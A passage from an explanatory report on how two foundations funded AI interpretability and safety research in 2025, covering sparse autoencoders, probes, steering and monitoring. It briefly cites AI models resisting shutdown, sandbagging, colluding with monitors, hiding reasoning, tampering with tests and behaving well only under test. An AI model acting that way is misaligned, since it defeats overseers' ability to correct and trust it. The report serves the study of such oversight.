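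On March 13, 2025, the foundation opened a second call, on inference-time compute, the extra computation a model does while answering a question. New "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 wrote out long chains of thought before answering, which made them much better at difficult problems. Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) invited applicants to name the most critical safety challenge or opportunity this had created and explain how they would address it. Applicants had until April 30 to respond in up to 500 words. Projects could last 12 to 18 months and cost up to $500,000.

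This call was more open to work on changing models. Six months earlier, the foundation had wanted methods for testing and evaluating models. It now added "improving", and one of the call's example questions was whether an intervention at inference time could disable a harmful capability. Steering is such an intervention, so it would have qualified.

The call also covered the faithfulness of chain-of-thought reasoning, which interpretability researchers care about. A written chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. A supervisor can learn a lot about a model by reading faithful reasoning, which weakens the case for studying activations, but may need other evidence when the reasoning is unfaithful. Schmidt Sciences asked how to measure faithfulness and whether increasing it makes models safer in practice, but didn't ask for white-box methods.

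The foundation lists 20 projects under this heading. At $500,000 each, they could have cost at most $10 million. Five titles are about whether people can read, trust or monitor a model's reasoning. One of the five concerns latent reasoning, in which the model reasons through its activations and produces no text for a supervisor to read. None of the 20 titles contains the word "interpretability".

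In both rounds, the foundation mostly funded the kind of researcher it said it wanted to support. It argues that philanthropists should back academics and nonprofits because the largest AI companies, which do most of the safety research on the largest models, have weaker incentives to do basic science that won't improve a product. The argument applies to interpretability too, perhaps more strongly, because university researchers often can't examine the internals of the most important models.

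### The review and the people who wrote it

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* appeared in January 2025. Apollo Research wrote it on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, which paid for the work and gave feedback. The review has 29 authors, who don't all believe in the same methods. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as Apollo's synthesis of their views, which may not reflect the view of any one author or employer.

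Six of the authors were at Apollo, including Lee Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai, who contributed equally and are listed first. Others came from nonprofits, small companies and universities such as Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey and Jeff Wu gave Anthropic as their employer, and Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy gave Google DeepMind.

All five authors from the large laboratories had worked on the SAE papers that the review assesses. Batson and Lindsey were on the team that studied Claude 3 Sonnet, Nanda and Conmy helped make Gemma Scope, and Wu had co-written OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 before moving to Anthropic. Sharkey had led the 2022 report that proposed the method. William Saunders, by then at the testing organization METR, had worked at OpenAI and contributed to its announcement of the Fast Grants.

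Many of the authors also depended on grants for interpretability research. In January 2024, Open Philanthropy had recommended $1 million over two years for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard to study whether language models form an internal picture of the user and of themselves, according to Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*. That September it recommended $737,000 for research, mentoring and free course materials by a group led by Atticus Geiger, according to Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work*. Two other authors, Nanda and David Bau, had received money from Open Philanthropy earlier.

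### Eight problems with dictionary learning

With so many of its developers among the authors, one might expect the review to go easy on dictionary learning. Instead, Sharkey and colleagues set out eight limitations:

- Putting an SAE's reconstructions into a model costs too much of the model's performance.
- SAEs are expensive to train for large models.
- The method assumes that networks represent features as directions, although the networks themselves are nonlinear.
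- It leaves the arrangement of the features relative to one another unexplained.
- It optimizes for sparsity, which may be a poor proxy for a useful description.
- It breaks down activations, not the mechanisms that produce them.
- Researchers can't straightforwardly apply it to every kind of network.
- The learned features may not include the concepts that somebody needs for a practical task.

The laboratories had already reported some of these problems, including the loss of performance and the gaps in what SAEs learn. Other problems would make the method look less promising even if engineers fixed everything the laboratories had measured.

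An SAE's encoder and decoder each need one weight for every combination of a learned feature and a number in the activation. For a single layer with 4,096 numbers and an SAE with a million features, that comes to 2 × 4,096 × 1,000,000, or about 8 billion weights, as many as some complete language models have. A researcher who wants to follow a computation through the whole model needs an SAE, or something like it, at every layer.

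The days of the week illustrate the problem with arrangement. Researchers have found language models that represent the days as points around a circle. If Monday is day 0, day *k* sits at an angle of *k* × 360/7 degrees, and a model can find the day three days later by rotating the point about 154 degrees. An SAE might learn seven features, each responding to one day. Even if all seven were perfectly readable, someone who looked at them one at a time would not learn that Tuesday is between Monday and Wednesday, or how the model counts forward from Friday. Better labels won't help, because the useful information is in the relation between the features.

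Because of the sixth limitation, an SAE falls short of what Olah had asked for. It translates activations, the intermediate results of a network's algorithms on particular inputs, but doesn't explain the algorithms themselves. Using one is a bit like reading a spreadsheet whose cells are all clearly labeled but whose formulas are hidden. You can see the profit for each month, and after enough months you can guess how the sheet calculates it, but you can't be sure whether your guess will hold for a kind of month you haven't seen.

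### What the authors wanted researchers to do

Some of the remedies in the review are more theoretical than anything in the laboratories' papers. Researchers still had no agreed definition of a feature, so they couldn't say what a perfect SAE would find. Sharkey and colleagues want a better account of how networks represent and compute things, which people could use to derive new ways of taking networks apart. They also suggest training models to be easier to take apart. Anthropic tried this in 2023 without success, which counts against one simple approach but leaves many others open.

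The review describes reverse engineering as taking the network apart, working out what each part does, and then checking whether that explanation is right. The checking has often been weak. It is easy to look at the passages that activate a feature, think of a plausible explanation, and treat it as a finding. It would be stricter to use the explanation to predict how the model behaves on new inputs or after a change to its activations, or to practice on a model whose workings are already known.

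The review also discusses how the research might be used. People could monitor a model for signs of dangerous reasoning, control its behavior more precisely, or predict what it will do in untested situations. They might also learn some science from a model that has found patterns people missed. These uses may not require a complete account of the network. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is lying can start with the concept of lying and look for the part of the network that represents it, for example with a probe, instead of cataloguing millions of features to find one related to lying.

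The review gives funders so many options that an SAE specialist, a theorist, and someone who builds lie detectors out of probes could each find a passage to support a grant application. It is much more useful for seeing what can go wrong with a proposal than for deciding which proposal to fund.

### Asking a field to map itself

Schmidt Sciences had good reasons to ask insiders. Interpretability was a young field, and program staff who read only its best-known papers would have learned more about memorable examples, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, than about reconstruction error. The people who had trained SAEs knew where SAEs failed. The foundation also got the views of 29 researchers with different employers and favorite methods in one place, more than it could have got from a few phone calls.

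The result eases the concern that laboratory staff would use the review to promote their own work. They put their names to a list of serious faults in a method their employers had spent heavily on, and criticism is usually more believable when it comes from people who helped build what they are criticizing.

But the critics had interests as well. Sharkey and others at Apollo were developing a method that takes apart a network's parameters instead of its activations, and the complaint that SAEs don't explain mechanisms is also an argument for that method. The complaint may well be correct, but a funder should still take that interest into account.

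A bigger weakness is that listing open problems presupposes that they deserve to be solved, so each failure becomes a reason for more research. Suppose SAEs turned out to be worse than probes at every safety task anyone tried. An interpretability researcher might conclude that the field needs better theory, while someone who studies black-box testing might conclude that the money should go to black-box testing. The paper's authors were mostly interpretability researchers. One of them, Stephen Casper of MIT, had criticized the field for years for its lack of practical results, but he also worked in it.

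Sharkey and colleagues do discuss industry's influence on the field. The industry laboratories' models, computing power and tools affect which questions look answerable. Including university researchers as authors only partly corrects for this, because many of them were using the same tools. A foundation that wanted an independent check could have paid someone with no stake in interpretability to test the field's methods against simpler ones, or to assess the review itself. Either would have cost very little compared with a $10 million round of grants.

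The review came too late to affect the 27 projects that Schmidt Sciences announced two weeks later, because the call for them had gone out the previous autumn. It also doesn't seem to have had much effect on the foundation's next call, which was on inference-time compute. Schmidt Sciences didn't issue a call specifically for interpretability research until 2026.

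## Open Philanthropy's $40 million call of February 2025

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy opened a $40 million call for technical AI safety research, about four times the size of the funding for the 27 projects Schmidt Sciences announced that month. Seven of the call's 21 research areas came under the heading "model transparency". These areas had no separate budget, so applicants who wanted to study a model's internals competed with those who wanted to study its behavior.

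### How researchers applied

The foundation expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and had substantially more available if enough good applications arrived. Its technical AI safety team had made $40 million in grants in the whole of 2024, according to a job notice, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025). Grants under the call would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, and applicants could ask for five kinds of support:

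- research expenses, such as computing or access to commercial models
- a single project lasting six months to two years, including salaries
- a start-up package for a new academic laboratory
- general support for an existing research organization outside academia
- money to start a new organization, or a new team at an existing one

Open Philanthropy checked new organizations more closely than other applicants and held them to a higher standard. People still looking for a faculty job could ask for a start-up package, even if they were also considering industry. An interpretability researcher with an offer from an AI company could therefore find out what the foundation would pay before deciding.

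Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, due by April 15. Open Philanthropy expected to reply within two weeks and invite some of them to send a full proposal, preferably within six weeks. It hoped to decide about two months after that, so the process could take around four months. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would probably be enough. The form stayed open until July 15 for applicants whom staff had asked to revise their first submission. Late applicants could also use it but were held to a higher standard.

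Open Philanthropy's staff wanted people to apply even if unsure whether their project fit. The launch announcement, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025), described the call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for funding.

Projects had to study large language models or produce insights that could plausibly transfer to them. The Circuits research on an image classifier would have had to meet the second condition. Open Philanthropy also limited indirect costs, the money a university takes for buildings and administration, to 10% of direct costs. If a university waived these charges for donations, the foundation might be able to give the funding as a gift instead.

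A reader commenting on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* asked whether the foundation had considered paying for useful research after it was finished. A funder can judge finished work better than a plan, and a large reward for success would encourage projects that are unlikely to succeed but valuable if they do. But most academics and nonprofits need money for salaries and computing before they have results. The reader suggested that investors could pay these costs in exchange for a share of the reward, though they would have to be willing to bet on AI safety research.

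### Stars and daggers

The foundation grouped its 21 areas into five clusters. It starred the areas it was especially eager to fund and marked with a dagger those where it would set a high bar. It asked anyone choosing between several areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally pick one with a star. The foundation also expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas, at a lower priority.

| Cluster | Areas | Stars | Daggers |
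|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Exploring sophisticated misbehavior | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 3 |

The model transparency cluster had more areas than any other but only one of the eight starred areas. Another starred area, on white-box estimates of how often a model misbehaves, was in "Trust from first principles". The number of areas in a cluster is weak evidence of how much the foundation meant to spend on it, because the staff could have divided the same subject into three areas or seven. The stars are a better guide to what the staff wanted. The other six starred areas were outside the clusters that deal with model internals, though some still left room for white-box methods.

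Some applicants may have missed the stars on the two white-box areas. The list of areas in *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* has stars for the first two clusters but none for the other three, so someone who read only the announcement would have concluded that the foundation had no favorites among the white-box areas.

### Two motivations

Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to prepare for two situations. In one, AI agents reach roughly the level of human professionals, and businesses, governments and armed forces give them important work. In early 2025, agents could match experts on the bar exam and do some realistic tasks that take a person a few hours, but they failed at many that take an expert a day. Open Philanthropy thought it prudent to prepare for agents that could, within a few years, do most of the work of office professionals.

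Open Philanthropy was especially worried that such an agent might accidentally become misaligned. Its staff called the reasons to expect this plausible but not conclusive. Models had sometimes acted strategically to avoid being shut down or retrained, and no developer had built one that reliably followed the developer's rules. Research can be useful here without deep understanding. For example, a probe that catches most attempts at sabotage would be worth having even if nobody could explain why it works.

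In the other situation, AI becomes far more capable than people, perhaps because human-level systems speed up AI research. The staff expected many safety methods to fail then, since most of them rely on the AI being unable to outsmart its supervisors. A sufficiently capable model might, for example, recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. The foundation was far from confident that any existing method would still work. It wanted a theory that could predict how a model will act in new settings. Researchers might develop one by understanding the model's internals, or through mathematics that doesn't require understanding the particular model.

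Fundamental research often takes decades to become useful, which is a problem if human-level AI might arrive within ten years. Open Philanthropy's staff replied that AI might take many years to become dangerously superhuman, or that society might deliberately slow it down. If neither happened, AI assistants might automate much of the research. People would then have to trust the assistants' work, so methods developed for the slower scenarios would also help in this one.

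Open Philanthropy didn't sort its research areas by motivation. In the clearest cases, monitoring a model with probes mainly serves the first motivation, and theory mainly serves the second.

### Using a model's internals for something practical

The starred area under model transparency was applications of white-box techniques. Open Philanthropy observed that interpretability had so far had limited real-world applications and that people had found few cases where it outperformed black-box methods. It asked for research that uses a model's internals for realistic tasks, such as steering the model, finding inputs that make it misbehave, removing dangerous knowledge from it, or detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities.

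Open Philanthropy (2025) set out what it wanted from each of the 21 areas in a separate guide. The only eligibility condition for this area was a comparison with the strongest baselines. One suggested project was to look for situations where prompting and further training both fail to change a model's behavior but steering might work. For example, researchers had observed models that kept concealing information even when explicitly prompted about it, and steering might make them more honest.

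The staff also wanted someone to test whether steering generalizes better than prompting or further training when there are only a few examples of the desired behavior. This is a common argument for steering, but nobody had settled whether it is true. The staff expected many goals in this area to be out of reach for current techniques, which don't describe a model's workings accurately enough, and they welcomed research into why the techniques fail.

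The activation monitoring area, which had no star, covered using probes to catch a model while it is doing something harmful. The usual alternative is a second model that reads the first one's inputs and outputs. According to Open Philanthropy, a probe might do better if the second model is too weak to detect subtle problems or is colluding with the first. Researchers had already built probes to detect falsehoods, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and code that tampers with its own tests. As far as the staff knew, none of these probes had yet proved useful for realistic oversight.

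Applicants in this area had to compare probes with strong baselines and to study monitoring rather than steering. The staff preferred probes that detect something about the model's output. A probe that responds when the model is about to state a falsehood is more useful than one that recognizes false sentences in what the model reads. One suggested project was building several quite different datasets of lying, training a probe on a few of them, and testing it on the others. One dataset might come from a game of deception, and another from models that stick to a false statement when challenged. If a probe trained on the game missed the second kind of lie, it had probably learned to detect some feature of the game rather than lying.

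### What counts as a strong baseline

Applicants who proposed to apply white-box techniques had to compare the best white-box and black-box methods available for the task. A project on steering would need to compare it with prompting and, where appropriate, with further training on examples or human feedback. Open Philanthropy also asked researchers to state the goal and what each method was allowed to use, such as the data and the degree of access to the model.

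Suppose steering reduces the share of harmful answers from 10% to 3%, but adding a sentence to the prompt instead reduces it to 2%. The steering result may still be scientifically interesting, but a developer has no reason to use it. In 2023 and 2024, the laboratories published many results for steering alone and few comparisons with prompting.

The right baseline for monitoring depends on how many labeled examples the researcher has. If there are plenty, the researcher should also use them to train the model itself as a classifier. If there are few, the baseline should be a model prompted to look for the bad behavior.

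A probe that performs worse than the baseline may still be useful alongside it. Suppose the baseline, a model given written instructions, misses 20% of bad actions, and a probe misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, so adding the probe cuts the misses by more than half. If the probe catches only what the model would have caught anyway, the pair still misses 20%. Combining them can also add false alarms, so a fair comparison between the pair and the baseline uses the same false alarm rate for both.

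The requirement is sensible but hard to enforce. Someone who has spent a year on a probe will probably tune it more carefully than the prompt it has to beat, and a funder can't easily see this in a proposal. The requirement also favors methods that win on current models. A method intended for superhuman AI might lose to prompting today and still deserve funding, since prompting relies on the model doing what people ask. The foundation left some room for such work by not requiring black-box baselines in its more basic areas, where researchers could get money without showing that their work was useful yet.

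### Estimating how often a model misbehaves

A model might misbehave too rarely for tests to catch, yet still do so regularly once millions of people use it. Suppose it does something terrible in one conversation out of a billion. A developer who tests a million conversations has about a 0.1% chance of seeing this happen. If users then have a billion conversations a day, it will happen about once a day.

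White-box estimation of rare misbehavior, the starred area under "trust from first principles", is about calculating the probability of such misbehavior without waiting for it to happen. Open Philanthropy based the area on work by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who had compared two ways of doing this.

One is importance sampling. The researcher deliberately tests inputs that are likely to cause the bad output, then corrects for having chosen them:

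$$P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,B(x)\right]$$

Here *p* is how likely an input is in normal use, *q* is how likely it is in the test, and *B* is 1 if the output is bad and 0 otherwise. The formula averages over inputs from the test. Suppose that only a certain phrase triggers bad output, that the phrase occurs in one input out of 10 million, and that the model responds badly to it 1% of the time. If the researcher can find the phrase, which is the hard part, and tests 10,000 inputs that contain it, about 100 will produce bad output. Each of those counts for a ten-millionth, so the estimate is 0.01 × 0.0000001, or one in a billion.

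The other method, activation extrapolation, doesn't require a triggering input. The researcher records activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution would lead to bad outputs. For example, suppose a model misbehaves whenever some number computed from its activations passes a threshold. On ordinary inputs, this number follows a bell curve, and the threshold is six standard deviations above the average. If the curve keeps its shape that far out, the probability is again about one in a billion. But the highest value in a sample of 10,000 ordinary inputs will usually be only about four standard deviations above the average, so the researcher has no data near the threshold. If the curve falls off more slowly there than a bell curve would, the true probability could be many times higher.

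Importance sampling did better than extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's comparison. The foundation, which counted importance sampling as a black-box method, was still more excited about extrapolation, because it might work for behavior that is too rare, or has too complicated a trigger, for importance sampling to find. This is a reasonable bet on the future, but it goes against the only result the foundation cited.

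The staff set no eligibility conditions and welcomed new methods for Wu and Hilton's test problems. They preferred settings where brute force can check the answer. For instance, a researcher could pick an output that appears once in a million samples, estimate its probability from a few thousand, and then run 100 million to check the estimate. The staff recommended the area to people with a strong theoretical background and told them to look at Schmidt Sciences' call as well. The work could help with human-level agents, but it fits the second motivation better, since the inputs on which a superhuman model fails will be even harder for people to find.

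The other area in the cluster was theory about what kinds of networks training tends to produce, including whether it is likely to produce models that scheme against their developers.

### Toy models and benchmarks

Three of the transparency areas were about improving interpretability itself. One covered ways to find the features a network represents, including alternatives to sparse autoencoders. The other two covered better material for researchers to practice on.

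In interpretability research, a toy model is a small, deliberately simplified network that shares some features with a larger one. Neel Nanda and colleagues had worked out in detail how a tiny network does modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Many researchers have since used this network to test their methods. Open Philanthropy thought it reasonable to worry that they had fitted their methods too closely to it and similar networks, so it wanted a wider range of fully understood toy models.

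Open Philanthropy would also fund toy models that explain something puzzling about large models. Applicants proposing one had to name the puzzle and say why it mattered. Those who wanted to reverse engineer a small network had to pick one that was simple enough to work out but still likely to teach them something new. One suggestion was to study small networks that update their beliefs as evidence comes in. Earlier research had found these beliefs in the networks' activations but hadn't explained how the networks compute them.

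Interpretability researchers have disagreed about how to measure progress and what counts as evidence for a claim about a network's computations. A standard set of benchmark tasks would let them compare methods. The foundation set no general conditions for benchmarks, but it wanted thoughtful ones and gave advice about one type, in which the researcher has to recover the algorithm a network carries out, which its makers already know.

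In an existing benchmark of this type, a separate component of the network performs each part of the algorithm. Real networks can mix several computations in one component, but this benchmark doesn't test whether a method can separate them. The suggested improvement was to train networks that carry out many algorithms at once, and to let training determine as much of their internal arrangement as possible.

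Both areas mostly serve the second motivation, since neither toy models nor benchmarks make deployed systems safer. They could also make research for the first motivation more reliable by letting researchers test monitoring methods on networks whose workings are known. A method that fails such a test is probably unsuitable for monitoring networks that researchers don't understand.

### Models that are easier to read

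The last two transparency areas were about building different models instead of interpreting existing ones.

Externalizing reasoning means getting a model to do more of its thinking in text. A language model produces each token in a forward pass, which is one run through all its layers. Claude 3 Sonnet's steps from Kobe Bryant to Sacramento took place within forward passes and were not written out. A much smaller model would have less room for hidden steps and would have to write them down, so a supervisor could read them.

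To be eligible, a project had to develop a way of training models that are very weak in a single forward pass but much stronger with a long chain of thought in ordinary language. It also had to go further in this direction than companies already had reason to go, and include a budget for testing the idea. In one example from Open Philanthropy, a strong model adds written reasoning to the training text before each hard-to-predict word, until predicting any word takes little hidden reasoning. A researcher then trains an extremely small model on the result.

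This would mainly help with human-level agents, because a superhuman model might hide meanings in its text that people can't detect. Reading a chain of thought is also a black-box method, so not everything under "model transparency" was interpretability in the usual sense.

The area called "more transparent architectures" was marked with a dagger. It covered designing language models to be easier to interpret from the start, and applicants could propose designs close to standard ones or very different from them. Researchers are more likely to learn something about the best models from a design close to the standard, but an unusual one might be far easier to understand. One idea was to reward a network during training for doing its work in the earliest layers possible. Simple operations, such as repeating a phrase from earlier in the text, would then happen in the first layers, and researchers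 could study more sophisticated reasoning separately in the later ones.

Applicants had to propose building a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a research model with only 70 million parameters. They also had to give a budget and test whether their model was easier to interpret than existing ones. Translating a component into ordinary language wasn't enough on its own, because people can also describe a matrix multiplication in words.

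Open Philanthropy marked research on training models to be easier to decompose with a dagger because the area had historically had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". The staff didn't dismiss the idea, but they added that they might lack the expertise to recognize a good proposal. The review that Schmidt Sciences commissioned had recommended this kind of training only a month before.

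### Who drew up the list

Open Philanthropy told applicants that its list of research areas was biased toward those its evaluators knew, which weren't necessarily the most important. The staff had also consulted technical advisors, whom they didn't name.

In a comment under *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, a disappointed reader argued that most of the call was about evaluating models or basic science, and very little was about building AI that does what its developers intend. In the reader's view, even the area on rare misbehavior would help only if developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of misbehavior without making the estimate unreliable, which the foundation hadn't made a requirement. The reader acknowledged that AI companies were better placed to do much of the missing research, which needs large models and a lot of computing,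 but thought academics should still attempt it.

Some of the bias was due to Jake Mendel, who joined the team a few months before the call and worked on its interpretability and theory sections. In a comment on Mendel's *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), a colleague wrote that the proposals in these areas were better than if the colleague had tried to write those sections. The colleague also thought that without Mendel the team would have made fewer grants for interpretability and theory, because he could evaluate such proposals faster and was more comfortable defending them. The post advertised jobs on the team, so both writers had a reason to emphasize how much one grantmaker can do, but their account matches what the foundation had told applicants in February.

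According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, Mendel had been a research scientist at Apollo Research, which wrote the review for Schmidt Sciences. The research cited under toy models includes a piece he co-wrote with Lucius Bushnaq. In 2021, the foundation had given the same job to Chris Olah of Anthropic. Because Mendel didn't come from one of the large laboratories, they had less direct control over the wording this time.

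The foundation had few people to choose from. Mendel recalled being told, when he got the offer, that he was the only remaining candidate and that there was nobody else to ask if he said no.

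## The weight the Open Philanthropy call gave to sparse autoencoders

Open Philanthropy dealt most directly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in a research area called "finding feature representations", which had neither a star nor a dagger. Its guide to the research areas called dictionary learning with SAEs and their descendants "a significant breakthrough" for identifying what a network represents. But in the short description of the same area in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the foundation said it wanted to focus on "diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders, currently the most widely studied approach".

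### Why praise a method and ask for others?

The staff called SAEs a breakthrough only in finding representations, not in making models safer. A probe can find a feature only if the researcher already has a concept in mind and, usually, labeled examples of it. SAEs had found huge numbers of readable features without either. The staff also listed older methods that don't need labels, such as singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into simpler parts, but didn't call any of them a breakthrough.

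A funder can believe that SAEs proved features can be found and still doubt that its next grant should go to SAEs. The staff observed that many researchers were already working hard on modified SAEs, and thought that small improvements might eventually fix the method's faults or that somebody might find uses for which the faults don't matter. This work would continue with or without more money from the foundation.

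To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is an even chance that SAEs can be fixed, and that if they can, each of 50 teams has an 8% chance of fixing them. A 51st team makes a difference only if SAEs are fixable and the other 50 teams all fail, so it raises the overall chance of success by about 0.06 percentage points. A team with a different method and only a 2% chance of success raises it by about one percentage point, because there is a roughly 50% chance that nobody else solves the problem.

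The calculation assumes that the SAE teams might all fail for the same reason. If their failures were independent, another SAE team could be the better choice, especially since it could use free tools such as Gemma Scope. The case for diversifying therefore depends on whether the faults come from the basic design of SAEs or only from the current versions.

### The faults on the list

Open Philanthropy listed four problems:

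- The arrangement of features relative to one another may be complicated.
- Reconstruction errors seem to matter for the model's performance and don't seem to be going away.
- It is unclear how many learned features really have a single meaning.
- SAEs fail to find the most "atomic" features, those that don't break down into simpler ones.

The laboratories had reported versions of several of these problems, but the staff also drew on people connected to the call. Jake Mendel, who worked on this part of it, had written about the first problem in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. Mendel argued that the theory of superposition is incomplete because the positions of features, such as the circle formed by the days of the week, contain information that the model probably uses. He didn't know what a better theory would look like, but thought it might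 be a hodgepodge of explanations for particular cases or something entirely new that replaces superposition.

The staff cited Lucius Bushnaq on the errors. He had written about toy models with Mendel and was also behind one of the alternatives the staff wanted to fund. These connections don't make the criticisms wrong, but they suggest that the foundation was also interested in alternatives because it had just hired somebody who knew them well.

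### Features that aren't directions

Most methods for finding features assume that a network represents each one as a direction. The staff saw weak evidence of exceptions in language models and strong evidence in other kinds of networks. They wanted researchers to look for features that SAEs miss because the network doesn't represent them as directions, preferably with methods that don't need labels.

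Linear probes can fail on a linear representation if researchers probe for the wrong feature. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes did badly at identifying the color of the piece on each square, which suggested a nonlinear representation. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that the model represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, which linear probes can identify easily.

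To see why color was hard to read, let *m* be 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black when *m* × *t* is 1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* can reproduce that product, so a linear probe fails even if the model represents both numbers as directions. In Othello, the model had learned a different feature, and Open Philanthropy asked for cases where that would be hard to argue.

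A nonlinear probe can multiply *m* by *t* itself and output a color that the model never computed. The staff called this mistake probe hallucination and suggested several checks. A researcher can test the probe on new kinds of data, or see whether altering the supposed feature changes the model's output in the expected way. A researcher can also train the same probe on random labels. If the probe identifies nouns with 95% accuracy but learns an arbitrary label for each word with 93% accuracy, its success with nouns is weak evidence about the model. A probe that does equally well on a suitably randomized model is suspect for the same reason.

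For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model has the feature. A probe that detects attempts to get around a model's safeguards is useful even if the model has no feature for them. The staff sent such projects to the areas on applications and monitoring, because this research area was for understanding what the network computes.

### Features that are always on

SAEs also assume that only a few features are active at once, but some may be active almost all the time. For example, a model has to track each token's position in the text. In an SAE that allows 32 active features per token, ten features that are almost always active would take up nearly a third of the places on almost every token.

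Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure for sparsity also leads SAEs to find very specific "microfeatures" instead of general ones. For example, an SAE might have many separate features for repeating different phrases from earlier in a text, while the model uses a single component for all of them. One suggested project was to merge microfeatures automatically. Other projects could study how SAEs handle position, where researchers already know something about the answer, and use what they learn to search for less obvious cases.

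### Taking apart the weights

Bilal Chughtai and Bushnaq had argued that researchers may never find a network's true features by studying activations at one place at a time. They proposed decomposing the network's parameters instead. Open Philanthropy invited applicants to build on early work by Dan Braun and colleagues or try something new.

In Braun's approach, the researcher writes all the network's weights *W* as a sum of components:

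$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

The components are trained so that the network needs only a few of them to give nearly the same output on any one input. Suppose a network answers questions about capitals and currencies. If it can answer the questions about capitals with one component, and removing that component doesn't affect its answers about currencies, the component is probably the mechanism for capitals. A sparse autoencoder would find features active in both kinds of question without separating the mechanisms.

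This method addresses the complaint that SAEs describe intermediate results rather than algorithms, but researchers had shown it working only on very small networks. Funding it meant giving up SAEs, whose faults were known, for a method that nobody had been able to check for faults at scale.

### The condition for applicants

The area's one eligibility condition was that applicants say which blind spot or limitation of sparse dictionary learning they were trying to fix. This gave SAEs a lot of influence over projects that didn't use them. An applicant with a method based on weights, or with an entirely different theory of what a feature is, still had to explain the proposal as an answer to a problem with SAEs.

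The staff also warned applicants about hill-climbing, which means making small changes to an existing technique to raise its score on an established metric. Thoughtful changes to SAEs were still in scope, but all else equal, the foundation was more likely to fund something substantially different if the applicant had a good reason for the difference.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) later explained why hill-climbing is risky. Researchers compare a new penalty or activation function with the old one on imperfect metrics, and others build on the winner. If the metrics rank SAEs reliably, many small gains add up to real progress. Otherwise, researchers pursue changes that only look better and overlook some that are better.

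### SAEs in the rest of the call

Open Philanthropy also mentioned SAEs in research areas where the goal was not to improve them. Under activation monitoring, it suggested several probe designs that might generalize better, including probes trained on an SAE's learned features instead of the raw activations. Researchers could also use the features to repair a probe. For example, if a probe for people's professions relies partly on gender, a researcher who can identify the gender features it uses can remove them and keep the rest.

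A more unusual use for SAEs appeared in a starred area on alternatives to adversarial training. Some researchers train models to behave well even when someone alters the models' activations, so they don't need to find a prompt that causes the bad behavior. They must limit the alterations to avoid training against activations that no real input could produce. They usually set a maximum distance from a known activation. The staff suggested instead limiting how many SAE features change, which might allow large but realistic alterations.

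Even the research area on more transparent architectures included a use for SAEs. A researcher could replace a model's early layers with plain-language questions, one for each SAE feature, and feed another model's answers into the later layers. The foundation thought this was probably too expensive and would be excited only about a version that solved that problem.

The staff were less encouraging in the area on applications, where they cited the bias study by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic as a case where steering with SAE features did not outperform prompting. The citation is accurate, but the study was less conclusive than it suggests. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports that turning up features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias scores in all nine categories of a standard test, but the team didn't try prompting on that test.

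Durmus and colleagues (2024), in their *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, compared feature steering with prompting on multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. The share of anti-abortion answers was 12.8% when a prompt told the model that it generally supported abortion rights, and 83% when a prompt told it the opposite. The same two prompts also moved anti-immigration answers from about 16% to 51%. Steering had similar side effects, with an anti-abortion feature affecting answers about immigration more than a feature for hostility to immigrants did. The researchers concluded that the comparison was "not clear-cut".

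There was stronger evidence against steering by the time the call opened. In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reported that prompting beat every steering method tested on two Gemma 2 models. But the staff also had an encouraging example from Adam Karvonen and others, in which steering with SAE features did better than prompting on a coding task. The prompt was so long that adding further instructions made the model neglect earlier ones. Open Philanthropy suggested looking for more tasks like this.

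### SAEBench as a yardstick

Open Philanthropy recommended that applicants proposing new ways of finding features use whichever tests suited their method from SAEBench, which Karvonen and others had released shortly before the call. The full study, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), appeared in March. The team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and scored them on eight metrics. Several team members were independent researchers, so the benchmark came largely from outside the laboratories that had made SAEs famous.

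One test checks whether a researcher can change a single fact without disturbing related ones. For example, a researcher might try to alter the SAE's features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still identifies French as the language Parisians speak. Other tests measure absorption or check whether one learned feature is enough to identify a concept.

Karvonen and colleagues found that better scores on the usual measures don't reliably lead to better performance on practical tasks. They also acknowledged that simpler methods beat SAEs on several SAEBench tests, which they kept to compare SAEs on a broad range of abilities. A good SAEBench score therefore shows that a method is better than other SAEs, but not necessarily that it is worth using.

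### A proposal for a better loss function

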